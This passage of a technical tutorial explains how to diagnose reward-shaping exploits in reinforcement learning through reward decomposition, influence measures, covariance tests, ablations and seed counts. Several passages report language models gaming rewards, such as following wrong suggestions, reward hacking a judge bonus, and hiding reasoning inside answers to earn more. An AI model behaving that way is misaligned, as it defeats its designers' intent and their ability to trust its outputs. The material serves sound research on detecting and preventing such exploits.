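With ten or more terms, an RDX becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the differences needed to explain the choice. The total disadvantage $d$ is the sum of the sizes of all the negative differences. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds $d$, found by adding positive differences from largest to smallest. The negative part is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is large enough that every difference in the positive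 part is needed to outweigh it.

For example, suppose the differences are +5, +4, −6 and −1. The total disadvantage is 7, so the positive part needs both +5 and +4. Without the +4, the positive part would be 5, which −6 alone outweighs, so the negative part contains only −6. For the marker loop, $d$ is 9.08, and the explanation is just the markers against the goal.

The one-way door matters because a Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy after one action. Without the door, an agent with a looping policy might step towards the goal, turn back and resume looping. Stepping towards the goal and looping immediately would then both have a goal value of zero and a time value of −1, but looping immediately would earn 0.20 points more marker reward. No term would count against the loop, even though it prevents the agent from reaching the goal. The designer can avoid this problem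 by calculating the component values for a step towards the goal followed by the reference policy.

Potential-based shaping can be used to check the estimates. Its component value is $-\Phi(s)$ whatever action the agent takes, so its entry in an RDX should be zero. A consistently nonzero entry suggests that the network's estimates are wrong or that the shaping code has a bug, such as not resetting the potential at the end of an episode.

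In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping terms almost entirely determined their agents' decisions. In one state near the pad, they expected avoiding a crash to be the most important reason for firing the main engine, but the minimal explanation consisted mostly of the shaping rewards for low velocity and closeness to the pad. These agents still landed safely and consistently, so shaping can determine nearly every action without producing an exploit, as long as it favours actions that also earn the most task reward in the long run.

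### How much each term changes the action

An RDX compares two actions, but a robot that sets the force in each joint has infinitely many to choose from. For these continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues measure a term's influence by how much the agent's action would change without it. Their ideal version compares the best policy under the full reward, $\pi^*$, with the best policy after removing term $i$, $\pi^*_{-i}$:

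$$I_i^*(s) = \lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{-i}(s) \rVert$$

The vertical bars stand for the distance between the two actions. Calculating this distance would require training another agent for every term, so the paper uses two approximations.

They begin by keeping the current policy's Q-values and removing only the term's contribution, which leaves $Q_{\neg i} = Q - w_i Q_i$. The influence is then the distance between the action that maximises $Q$ and the action that maximises $Q_{\neg i}$. Finding these maxima can be slow with continuous actions, so they replace each maximisation with a small step uphill from the agent's current action $\bar a$. If $\lambda$ is the step size, the distance between the two new actions is

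$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \rVert = \lambda\, |w_i|\, \lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a) \rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_a$ measures how steeply a value changes as the action changes. The right-hand side follows because the two Q-values differ only by $w_i Q_i$. Dividing each term's influence by the sum over all terms gives its fractional influence. A term whose value is large but the same for every action has no influence, so this measure avoids blaming a term just because it makes up most of the return.

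The gradient version can assign the task reward and the shaping term equal influence even when removing one would change the agent's choice much more than removing the other. Suppose an agent chooses a speed $a$, with $Q_R = -a^2$ for the task reward and $Q_F = -3(a-1)^2$ for the shaping term. The total is highest at a speed of 0.75. Removing the shaping term would lower the best speed by 0.75, to 0, while removing the task reward would raise it by only 0.25, to 1. Yet at 0.75 the two slopes are −1.5 and +1.5, so each component has a fractional influence of one half.

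At a smooth peak of the total reward, the slopes of $R$ and $F$ must add up to zero, so a fully trained agent may always show an even split between them. The shares can differ while the agent is still learning or when the best action is at the limit of its range. A better way to compare $R$ with $F$ in a trained agent is to sample many actions and find the best one with and without each term, as in the earlier approximation.

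Influence also has no sign, so a term that pushes the agent towards an exploit has the same influence as one that pushes equally hard against it. After finding an influential term, the designer still needs an RDX to see which behaviour the term favours.

### Influence in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

MacGlashan and colleagues tracked mean fractional influence over ten Lunar Lander training runs. The landing bonus had little influence at first, when the agent rarely landed. The crash penalty's influence was large early on and then fell, suggesting that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues read as possible overreliance on shaping.

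That reading is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish an exploit. Their agents, like those in Juozapaitis and colleagues' experiment, eventually learned good policies for this task without further tuning. The designer would still have to check whether the shaping terms discourage a better landing policy.

Influence was more useful in the hard version of Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot must cross ground with pits and other obstacles. The reward includes a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for falling. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty first. Early in training, the penalty had more influence than the bonus, the estimated value of moving forward was close to zero, and the robot often stood still.

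MacGlashan and colleagues responded by multiplying the failure penalty by 0.01 at the start and gradually raising the multiplier to 1. Over ten runs, this schedule significantly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 gradient steps and made learning faster. The agent could keep its component estimates as the weight changed because each component's value estimate excludes that component's weight.

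A fall is a bad outcome in itself, so the penalty belongs in the task reward. Agents stood still because they had not yet found something better, and even those trained with the constant penalty eventually learned good policies. Dropping the penalty permanently because of its large influence would have removed a correct part of $R$. The schedule instead changed the training and restored the original reward by the end.

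A reward term's influence can change within an episode. In a recorded walk, the forward bonus dominated except at two points. At one, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the failure penalty dominated until the robot was stable again. At the other, the robot could not get past an obstacle and stood still to avoid falling. Averages over episodes would hide both moments, so the designer should plot influence around the steps where the exploit begins.

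MacGlashan and colleagues point out that component values describe only the current policy. Changing the weights shows what this policy would earn under another reward, but not what the agent would learn if it trained on that reward. In the marker task, setting the marker weight to zero in the table makes heading for the goal look better than looping, with 8.08 points against −1. An agent retrained without the markers might instead learn the shortcut through the wall, which isn't in the table.

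### Which term makes the exploit more common

Component values explain why a policy chooses an exploit, but not how training made the exploit common. To study that, the designer needs to express the exploit as a number. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as any function that assigns each policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. The natural choice here is the exploit's frequency, $p$.

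The simplest case is a task with one decision. The agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, receives reward $r(a)$, and the episode ends. Let $e(a)$ be 1 if the action is an exploit and 0 otherwise, so that $p = \sum_a \pi(a)e(a)$. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter $\theta_a$ for each action, and $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$.

Natural policy gradient is a learning method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. For this policy, it adds $\eta(r(a) - \bar r)$ to each $\theta_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ is the agent's current average reward. If the step is small, the new probabilities are

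$$\pi'(a) \approx \pi(a)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(r(a) - \bar r)\big]$$

Actions with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others become less likely. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient methods follow the replicator equation, which describes how fitter variants spread through a population. Adding up the change over all exploiting actions gives

$$\Delta p \approx \eta \sum_a \pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)\,e(a) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, e)$$

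The covariance is positive if exploiting actions earn more than average. Since the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, training on $R + F$ changes the exploit's frequency by

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,e) + \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,e)$$

so the designer can attribute part of the change to each reward. The same split works for individual terms. Because $e$ is either 0 or 1, each covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the term's average with the exploit and its average without it.

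Treating a whole episode as one choice gives a rough version of this test for longer tasks. Suppose the marker task has a 100-step limit and no discounting, and the agent loops in 10% of episodes. The loop earns −1 under $R$ and 10 under $F$. Early in training, the agent might wander in the other episodes, earning −1 under $R$ and 0.4 under $F$. Later, it might follow the intended route in those episodes, earning 9.8 under $R$ and 0.8 under $F$.

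| What the agent does in the other 90% of episodes | Cov(R, e) | Cov(F, e) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders until time runs out | 0.000 | +0.864 | +0.864 |
| Takes the intended route | −0.972 | +0.828 | −0.144 |

With this time limit, comparing returns indicates that the learner is stuck, and the covariances show how it got stuck. Before the agent finds the goal, looping and wandering earn the same task reward, but the shaping term makes looping more common. If the agent almost always loops before it has found the route to the goal, it may never learn that the route earns more.

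This test measures the covariance between each term's weighted return and a label for whether each logged episode contains the exploit. It should use batches from before and during the exploit's rise. Once nearly every episode contains the exploit, the label's variance, $p(1-p)$, is close to zero, where $p$ is the fraction of episodes with the exploit. All the covariances then shrink, even though the reward still favours the exploit.

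Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the wider question of why training makes some traits more common. Van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes the responsible training pressures quantitatively, and verify it empirically across several training pipelines. They aim to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can correct the cause.

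The covariance split is exact only for very small updates to the simple policy above. In a neural network, making one action more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version that holds for updates of any size. For a trait with a fixed definition, the change in its average level is $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, e)$, where $\omega$ is each output's new probability divided by its old one and $e is the output's trait level. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It doesn't show which reward term caused the change, because $\omega$ combines the effects of all the terms.

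A positive covariance also doesn't show that a term rewards the exploit itself. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it based only on whether its answer was correct. In runs where the suggestion was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate set of questions. Following suggestions had correlated with correct answers during training, so it became more common even though no term rewarded it directly.

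A shaping term can covary positively with an exploit just because the exploit accompanies behavior the term rewards. For example, if the term rewards a robot for reaching markers, a robot that limps may earn more shaping reward than one that can't yet walk, even though the term doesn't reward limping. Comparing limping episodes with normal walking episodes that reach the same markers would show this, because their shaping returns would be equal.

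## Removing and rescaling reward terms

The tests so far examine existing policies. To find out what the agent would have learned from a different reward, the designer has to change the reward and retrain. In an ablation, researchers remove one part and keep everything else fixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes ablation from sensitivity analysis, which varies a setting instead of switching it off. For a reward term, both belong in one experiment, because removing the term means setting its weight to zero.

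### Running an ablation

Before any retraining, the designer needs to write a rule for recognising the exploit. For the marker loop, the rule could be that the agent enters the same marker more than ten times in an episode. The designer then trains one group of agents on the full reward and another without the suspect term. Both groups use the same random seeds, network, learning rate and number of training steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives code that builds each variant by copying a locked configuration and changing one field, which helps prevent a second, accidental change.

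Each trained agent then plays the same evaluation episodes, and the designer records how often the exploit appears and the average task return. The designer can't compare the groups by total training reward, because one group's reward includes a term that the other's doesn't.

| Exploit after removal | Task return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Rises to about the reference policy's | The term paid for the exploit |
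| Disappears | Stays low | The agent may have stopped learning |
| Disappears | Rises above the reference policy's | The agent has found a better solution or a flaw in the task reward |
| Persists | Stays low | Another term may also pay for it, or the learner is stuck |
| Persists | Matches or exceeds the reference policy's | The task reward is flawed |

Both groups have to train for longer than the exploit took to appear. In Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a language model that searched for information before answering was already exploiting its reward by step 1,000. Verma later tried removing terms from a revised reward one at a time. The run without the reward for basing answers on retrieved text ran out of memory at about step 618, and Verma paused the run without the penalty for searching at about step 250. Verma treats these results as incomplete because an agent that behaves well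 for 250 steps may still find an exploit by step 1,000.

### Sweeping the marker bonus

In the marker task, the weight to vary is the bonus $b$ for entering a marker, originally 0.2. The intended route enters 4 markers, the loop enters one marker 100 times, and the shortcut through the wall enters none. Without discounting, their returns under the shaped reward are

$$J_{route} = 9.80 + 4b, \qquad J_{loop} = -2.00 + 100b, \qquad J_{shortcut} = 9.95$$

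The intended route overtakes the shortcut when the bonus $b$ exceeds 0.0375 ($4b > 0.15$). The loop overtakes the intended route when $b$ exceeds about 0.123 ($96b > 11.80$).

| Bonus b | Shortcut | Intended route | Loop | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.95 | 9.80 | −2.00 | Shortcut |
| 0.03 | 9.95 | 9.92 | 1.00 | Shortcut |
| 0.10 | 9.95 | 10.20 | 8.00 | Intended route |
| 0.20 | 9.95 | 10.60 | 18.00 | Loop |

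Deleting the bonus therefore stops the loop and exposes the shortcut. The log would look excellent, because the goal sensor fires in every episode and the task return rises from −2 to 9.95. The only warning is that 9.95 is higher than the intended route's return of 9.80.

The flaw in $R$ is still there with a bonus of 0.1, even though that bonus seems to solve both problems. The intended route now beats the shortcut by only 0.25 points. The table also leaves out the policy of looping for 180 steps before going to the goal. That policy earns $8 + 94b$, which beats the intended route whenever $b$ is above 0.02, so no bonus makes the intended route the best available policy.

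The range between the two thresholds also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortcut is the best of the original three policies when the bonus is below about 0.24, the loop is best when the bonus is above that, and the intended route is never best.

Recalculating the returns of saved policies at new reward weights takes no training and shows which weights change the policies' ranking. It can't reveal a policy that no agent has learned yet, such as the delayed arrival, so the designer should also retrain at a few weights on either side of each point where the ranking changes.

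The sweep should cover a wide range and include zero. When the bonus is halved from 0.4 to 0.2, the loop still earns the most reward, which could wrongly suggest that the markers don't contribute to the exploit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a related problem in language models trained on several rewards. When one objective was much easier than the others, the model often concentrated on it regardless of the weights.

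### Removing one term or several

Most rewards have more than one shaping term, so the designer has to choose which combinations to train on. A leave-one-out design starts with the full reward and removes each term in turn. An add-one-in design starts with the task reward alone and adds each shaping term in turn. A full factorial design covers every combination, so $k$ shaping terms require $2^k$ versions of the reward.

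The first two designs can give misleading results when an exploit needs two terms together. Suppose the marker bonus of 0.2 is the sum of two terms, 0.1 for touching a marker and 0.1 for reaching a waypoint, and the waypoints are on the same tiles as the markers. Without discounting, the best of the original three policies under each combination of terms is as follows.

| | Waypoint term on | Waypoint term off |
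|---|---|---|
| **Marker term on** | Loop | Intended route |
| **Marker term off** | Intended route | Shortcut |

Removing either term stops the loop, so leave-one-out makes each term look like the sole cause. Adding either term on its own never produces the loop, so add-one-in makes both terms look harmless. Leave-one-out also misses the shortcut because it never removes both terms at once.

If each term gives 0.2 instead of 0.1, either one alone is enough to make looping worthwhile. The agent then keeps looping when a leave-one-out test removes either term. The designer may conclude that the shaping term does not contribute to the exploit and start editing the task reward.

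A factorial design measures this interaction directly. Let $p_{AB}$ be the exploit's frequency with both terms, $p_A$ and $p_B$ its frequency with only one, and $p_0$ its frequency with neither. The interaction is

$$I = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0$$

The interaction between the two terms is zero if their effects add up. If agents always learn the best of the three policies, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the loop needs both terms, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either term alone is enough.

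Training on every combination of shaping terms soon becomes impractical. Eight terms have 256 combinations, which take 1,280 training runs with five seeds each. Training on the full reward, the task reward alone, and every leave-one-out and add-one-in variant takes only 18 combinations, or 90 runs. If the leave-one-out and add-one-in runs give conflicting results for some terms, the designer can train on every combination of just those terms.

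Switching reward terms on and off won't reveal some faults in how the reward combines them, so a designer who suspects such a fault should also test changes to the formula. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a language model that learned to judge long answers using tools. Its reward included a bonus for choosing the right tools, but only when the judgment was correct. Without the bonus, the model avoided the tools and its judgments got worse. Doubling the bonus made little difference, but giving it regardless of correctness led to reward hacking.

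### A coding agent with eight shaping terms

For a 2026 Stanford course project, two students trained a small network to direct a language model as it repaired Python programs. At each step the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. The task reward was 1 for stopping when the program passed all the tests available to the agent. A second version subtracted a penalty for computation used. A third added eight shaping terms to the task reward, including bonuses for writing new tests, running tests after an edit and reducing the number of failing tests.

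The students trained five agents on each reward and tested them on 29 held-out problems. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved about 74% of the problems, and those trained with the cost penalty solved about 78%. None of the five agents trained with the shaping terms solved any. Running tests made up 31% of their actions, compared with 8% for the cost-penalty agents, and stopping made up 4%, compared with 19%. Their episodes lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2, out of a maximum of 20. Agents could earn the task reward only by stopping, but after stopping they could collect no more bonuses.

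Four of the five solved 80% to 90% of a smaller sample of problems early in training and then fell to zero, while the fifth never solved any. An early checkpoint of one of those four would make a good reference policy. If it earns less shaped reward than the final agent, the shaping term caused the collapse.

The students had suspected the bonus for running tests after an edit, which originally rewarded every such run. They changed it to reward only the first run after each edit, but the agents still collapsed, so the students concluded that the loophole was not confined to that term. This resembles the case in which either of two terms is enough to sustain the exploit. However, the patched bonus still rewarded alternating between edits and tests, and the students did not remove the terms one by one. Their experiment is good evidence that the collapse came from the eight terms as a group,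 but it doesn't identify which of them caused it.

### What else a removal changes

Removing a shaping term also changes which situations the agent encounters. Without the markers, the agent may never find the goal and wander until time runs out. The exploit loop would disappear, but the task return would stay at −2 and the agent still would not do the task.

A useful control removes the incentive to loop but keeps some of the guidance. The designer replaces the marker bonus with potential-based shaping whose potential rises along the route and returns to zero when the episode ends. This shaping can't change how the policies rank under $R$. If the agent then stops looping and reaches the goal, lost guidance can't explain the change, and the original bonus is the likely cause of the loop.

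Removing a penalty can also create an exploit that the full reward prevented. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports an experiment that removed each of five reward terms in turn when training a language model to call software tools. Without the term for the quality of its tool inputs, the model began making calls aggressively. Its score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark and rose on another. A designer who looked only at the second benchmark would have thought the removal was an improvement.

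*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a model that learns when to reason before answering. The simplest reward gave 2 points for a correct answer without a reasoning stage and 1 point for a correct answer with one. When training used only this reward, without the terms meant to prevent cheating, the answers without a reasoning stage became much longer. This suggests that the model was reasoning within those answers to get the higher reward.

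Reward normalisation is harder to notice because the training code may do it automatically. Gymnasium's `NormalizeReward` uses statistics from past episodes to rescale rewards and keep their variance roughly constant. Suppose the task reward and the shaping term vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}$, or about 3.2. If the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, removing the shaping term makes the task reward the agent receives about 3.2 times as large.

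The ratios between the remaining terms stay the same, but the terms become larger relative to everything outside the reward. For example, many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random. That bonus now counts for less than a third as much, which alone may make the agent explore less.

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, has the same problem. It scores each of several responses to the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward term separately before adding them up. Removing one term then leaves the others unchanged at that stage, though a final normalisation of the total can still rescale them. In the sweep, multiplying a raw reward by ten has no effect under separate normalisation, because its standard deviation also becomes ten times as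 large. The designer has to vary a weight that the code applies after normalising each term.

The simplest precaution is to save the reward normalisation scale from the full-reward run and use it for every variant. Gymnasium's reward normalisation wrapper has a setting that stops it from updating its statistics. If the result changes when updating is switched back on, the designer should not attribute the whole effect to the missing term.

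### How many seeds to train

Two agents trained on the same reward can learn different behaviour by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Henderson and colleagues, who changed only the random seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. Running more evaluation episodes measures one trained agent more precisely but doesn't show what another training run would produce.

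If each run either ends in the exploit or doesn't, the designer can compare the number of exploiting runs in each group. With three runs per group, even a perfect split, where every run in one group exploits and none in the other does, is weak evidence. If three of the six runs would have exploited whatever the designer removed, all three would fall into the same group by chance one time in ten. With five runs per group, a perfect split happens by chance in only 2 of 252 cases, or less than 1%.

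A small group of seeds also gives only a rough estimate of how rare the exploit has become. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds per variant and Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion. When none of the 50 seeds shows a behaviour, the 95% interval for its true frequency runs from 0 to 7.1%. When none of five seeds shows it, the same formula gives an interval from 0 to 43%.

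For the task return, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of perhaps ten seeds. The designer pairs runs that share a seed and calculates $s$, the standard deviation of the differences between them. If $\Delta$ is the smallest average difference worth detecting, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level is about

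$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $s = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$, that is about 32 runs per group. Sharing seeds helps less here than when scoring saved policies, because agents training on different rewards soon act differently and encounter different situations.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how unreliable results from very few seeds can be. Across its tasks, the relative width of the confidence interval averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar results and therefore a narrow interval, but results from the next 17 runs contradicted it.

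### Learning the weights automatically

An earlier method automates the sweep by adjusting the weight of the shaping term during training. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, trained agents on

$$R(s,a) + z(s,a)F(s,a)$$

where the weight $z$ can differ between states and actions. Their algorithm alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy under the weighted sum. The second estimates how a change in the weights would change the policy, and moves them in the direction that should increase the task return.

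The method was tested on cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward is −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise. One test added a harmful shaping term that subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents trained on the plain sum of the two rewards performed poorly throughout. The method's learned weights on the shaping term started at 1 and became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. With continuous actions, two variants of the method kept the pole up for about 180 steps and a third for about 130.

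A negative weight is evidence that the term, as written, works against the task reward. But the weight comes from an agent whose policy and weights have changed together, so it doesn't show what an agent would learn from scratch without the term. The designer can use the negative weight to choose which term to remove first.

A single weight for the whole term can also hide a fault that affects only some states. Hu and colleagues found that a single learned weight worked faster than state-dependent weights when the shaping term was uniformly helpful or harmful. When they made the term helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left, the state-dependent weights did better. An ordinary ablation has the same limitation as a single weight, because removing the whole term also removes its useful part.

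The method can't detect a flaw in $R$, because it adjusts the weights to increase the task return. In the marker task, it could reduce the bonus until the agent takes the shortcut, and the task return would improve.

### Repeating the ablation with another algorithm

Designers often tune a reward by trial and error with one learning algorithm, and the result may not work with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

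One reward function produced an average total task score over training of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The difference remained statistically significant in a repeat of the comparison with 30 runs. When 107 reward functions were ranked by task score under each of four algorithms, the rankings were essentially uncorrelated for four of the six pairs of algorithms, and the highest correlation was 0.25. Changing the discount factor or learning rate of a single algorithm also changed the ranking.

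In a separate study, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. They checked for overfitting among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

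Task return may drop after an ablation only because the designer tuned the remaining terms to work with the missing one, and the learning rate or the other weights now need adjusting. The designer should repeat the main comparison with a second algorithm and tune both versions of the reward about equally. If the exploit disappears and task return recovers with both algorithms, the removed term is the likely cause. If the algorithms give different results, the designer can score the learned policies under each reward, using the same discount factor and time limit, since a policy's return doesn't depend on which algorithm produced it.

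### Reporting the result

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) proposes nine reporting criteria for studies of shaping that changes during training. Five apply directly to an ablation.

| What to report | What readers can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| A baseline trained without shaping | That the shaping caused the result |
| Performance under the task reward throughout training | That more shaped reward meant better performance of the task |
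| Similar tuning for every version | That the reward mattered more than the effort spent on tuning |
| The number of seeds and the spread of their results | That the difference was larger than chance variation |
| A test with deliberately misleading shaping | That the training method tolerates bad guidance |

For shaping that changes during training, Bahrpeyma also asks for a comparison with the best fixed potential and a run in which the shaping stops adapting. Under the other two criteria, researchers disclose implementation problems that could invalidate a guarantee and say whether the task is naturally sparse or became sparse when they removed rewards from an existing benchmark. This matters because a modified benchmark may still have a smooth structure that makes shaping unusually effective. Bahrpeyma proposes these criteria but has not checked published studies against them.

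The Stanford project shows why the designer should measure performance under the task reward throughout training. Evaluating only near the start would have made the shaped reward look successful, and evaluating only at the end would not have shown that four of the five agents could do the task earlier in training. For exploits, the designer should also report the independent success measure from the training log.

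## Testing whether the exploit survives under the sparse task reward alone

The most thorough ablation removes every shaping term and trains a new agent on $R$. If the exploit still appears and earns at least as much task return as the intended behaviour, the task reward is flawed. But with a sparse reward, the new agent often learns nothing, and then the designer can't conclude anything from the test.

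For example, Wang and colleagues trained ten agents without shaping for 3,000 episodes in DoorKey-8×8, the grid world with a key and a locked door. On average, the agents reached the goal in 2.3% of their last 100 episodes. Hand-written shaping raised success to 100%, so the algorithm could learn the task. Without shaping, almost every episode returns zero, whether the agent circles, wanders or stands still. The agent therefore shows neither the exploit, circling, nor the intended behaviour, fetching the key. It would also fail to reveal a flaw in $R$, such as a goal sensor that works through a wall.

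Adding a general exploration bonus may not help. Wang and colleagues tried a bonus for unfamiliar states at three strengths, and the best reached 0.9% success on this task. Shrinking the task to 5×5 worked much better. Agents without shaping succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on that version, so training from scratch on $R$ can be informative there.

The test fails because it confuses whether the exploit would be optimal under $R$ with whether a learner would find it. The first depends only on the reward and the environment, while the second also depends on the algorithm, its exploration and the length of training. The answers can differ, as in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its score is so sparse that many agents barely progress, yet *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search algorithm that exploited a bug in the game's treasure room. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring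 trajectory used the bug. Training an agent that never reached the treasure room would not have revealed the exploit.

Scoring recorded episodes and solving a small version of the task help determine whether the exploit is optimal. Continuing training from the exploiting policy and from the reference policy shows what a learner does under $R$.

### Scoring recorded exploit episodes

The quickest procedure, which takes minutes and needs no training, is to run the task-reward code on recorded episodes of the exploit and of the reference policy, then calculate $\Delta R$. The sign of $\Delta R$ has the same meaning as before.

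Finding one policy with a higher return under $R$ proves that the exploit isn't optimal. In DoorKey, circling returns 0 under $R$ and reaching the goal returns a positive amount, so one successful episode is enough to show that circling isn't optimal, which ten training runs could not show. If the exploit's return is instead equal to or higher than the other policy's, a third policy may still score higher than both.

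The recordings must include everything $R$ depends on, such as whether the door is open. It helps to store the reward terms separately. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) does this for simulated robots, so the training code can recalculate the reward of an old transition under any weights. The designer should also check why each episode ended. If the shaping code stops an episode when the robot leaves a marked path, the recording omits any task reward the robot would have earned afterwards. The designer then has to rerun the saved policy without that rule.

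### Solving a small version exactly

Scoring episodes covers only the behaviours that somebody recorded. When the task has few enough states, value iteration can find the best policy among all possible ones. The algorithm starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\big]$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The designer runs it once with $r = R$ and once with $r = R + F$, then lists the best actions in each state. No exploration is involved, so the sparseness of $R$ doesn't matter.

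Each pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and true values between 0 and 2, 528 passes bring every error below 0.01. A computer does this almost instantly for a small grid. If the agent never drops the key and the goal reward doesn't depend on the time taken, one fixed DoorKey-8×8 layout has at most 864 combinations of 36 positions, 4 directions, 2 key states and 3 door states. Most of the effort is the designer's work in writing the model.

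This worked example uses the same shaping reward that made an agent walk in circles in DoorKey, but in a much simpler room. The room is a square of free cells, with the goal just beyond the right end of the top row. The agent starts at the left end of that row, facing right, and can move forward or turn left or right. Every forward action that moves the agent earns 0.02 points. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. There is no time limit, and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

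| Room | Going to the goal, R | Going to the goal, R + F | Circling, R | Circling, R + F | Best under R + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 cells | 0.990 | 1.030 | 0 | 1.005 | Going to the goal |
| 3 × 3 cells | 0.980 | 1.040 | 0 | 1.340 | Circling |

In both rooms, going straight to the goal is best under $R$. In the larger room, circling is best under $R + F$, which makes it a shaping artifact. In the smaller room, the agent has to turn after every step, so only half its actions earn the bonus, and going straight to the goal is still best under $R + F$. A designer who had simplified the task to a 2-by-2 room would have concluded that the bonus was safe. It is worth solving the task at several room sizes to check whether the best policy changes.

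The result also depends on how the bonus is coded. If it also rewarded forward actions that a wall blocks, the agent could turn and push against a wall forever, earning 1.98 points, which is more than it would get for reaching the goal in either room.

A simplified model can also leave out the fault that caused the exploit. If the designer writes a clean grid with a working goal, value iteration will never find the shortcut through the wall. The designer can reduce this risk by building the transition table from calls to the real environment's step function in every state. Value iteration also uses the full state, while the agent may see only part of the grid, so the agent may be unable to follow the model's best policy.

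Under a sparse reward, several policies can tie for best. With no discounting and no time penalty, circling a hundred times before going to the goal earns exactly as much under $R$ as going there directly. Software that prints one best action per state will break these ties arbitrarily, so the designer should print every action that ties for best.

### Continuing training with the shaping switched off

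The next procedure starts from the policy that already exploits the reward. The designer copies the checkpoint, sets $F$ to zero in the copy, and continues training, recording the exploit's frequency and the task return at regular intervals. For each seed, this takes a fraction of the compute of a full training run. If the exploit fades and the task return rises to the reference policy's level, $R$ was not sustaining the exploit.

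The exploit may persist even if $R$ doesn't reward it, because training often leaves an agent with almost no exploration. Suppose the marker agent chooses 100 times per episode whether to loop or leave, and loops with probability 0.999 each time. It leaves about once in ten episodes, and must then follow most of a 20-step route before it earns anything. Its policy also changes slowly. In the one-decision policy used earlier to compare covariances, the change in the exploit's frequency $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 250 times smaller at $p = 0.999$ than at $p = 0.5$.

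The agent's value estimates may also still reflect $R + F$. For example, a Q-learning agent standing between the marker and the one-way door values the loop at 9.05 points and the route to the goal at 8.81. With $F$ removed, the loop is worth −1, but the agent corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state, which is also too high. A full update of both states in the loop removes only about 1% of the error on average. Here the two options were nearly equal, so the loop's estimate falls below 8.81 after three updates. If the marker bonus had been 1 point instead of 0.2, the estimates would have started at 49.25 and 11.74, and the loop's would have stayed higher for 136 updates. Most learners take even longer because they move only part of the way towards each new target.

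Finally, even accurate estimates may not change the agent's behavior, because looping and wandering earn the same task return until the agent reaches the goal.

### Controls for the switch

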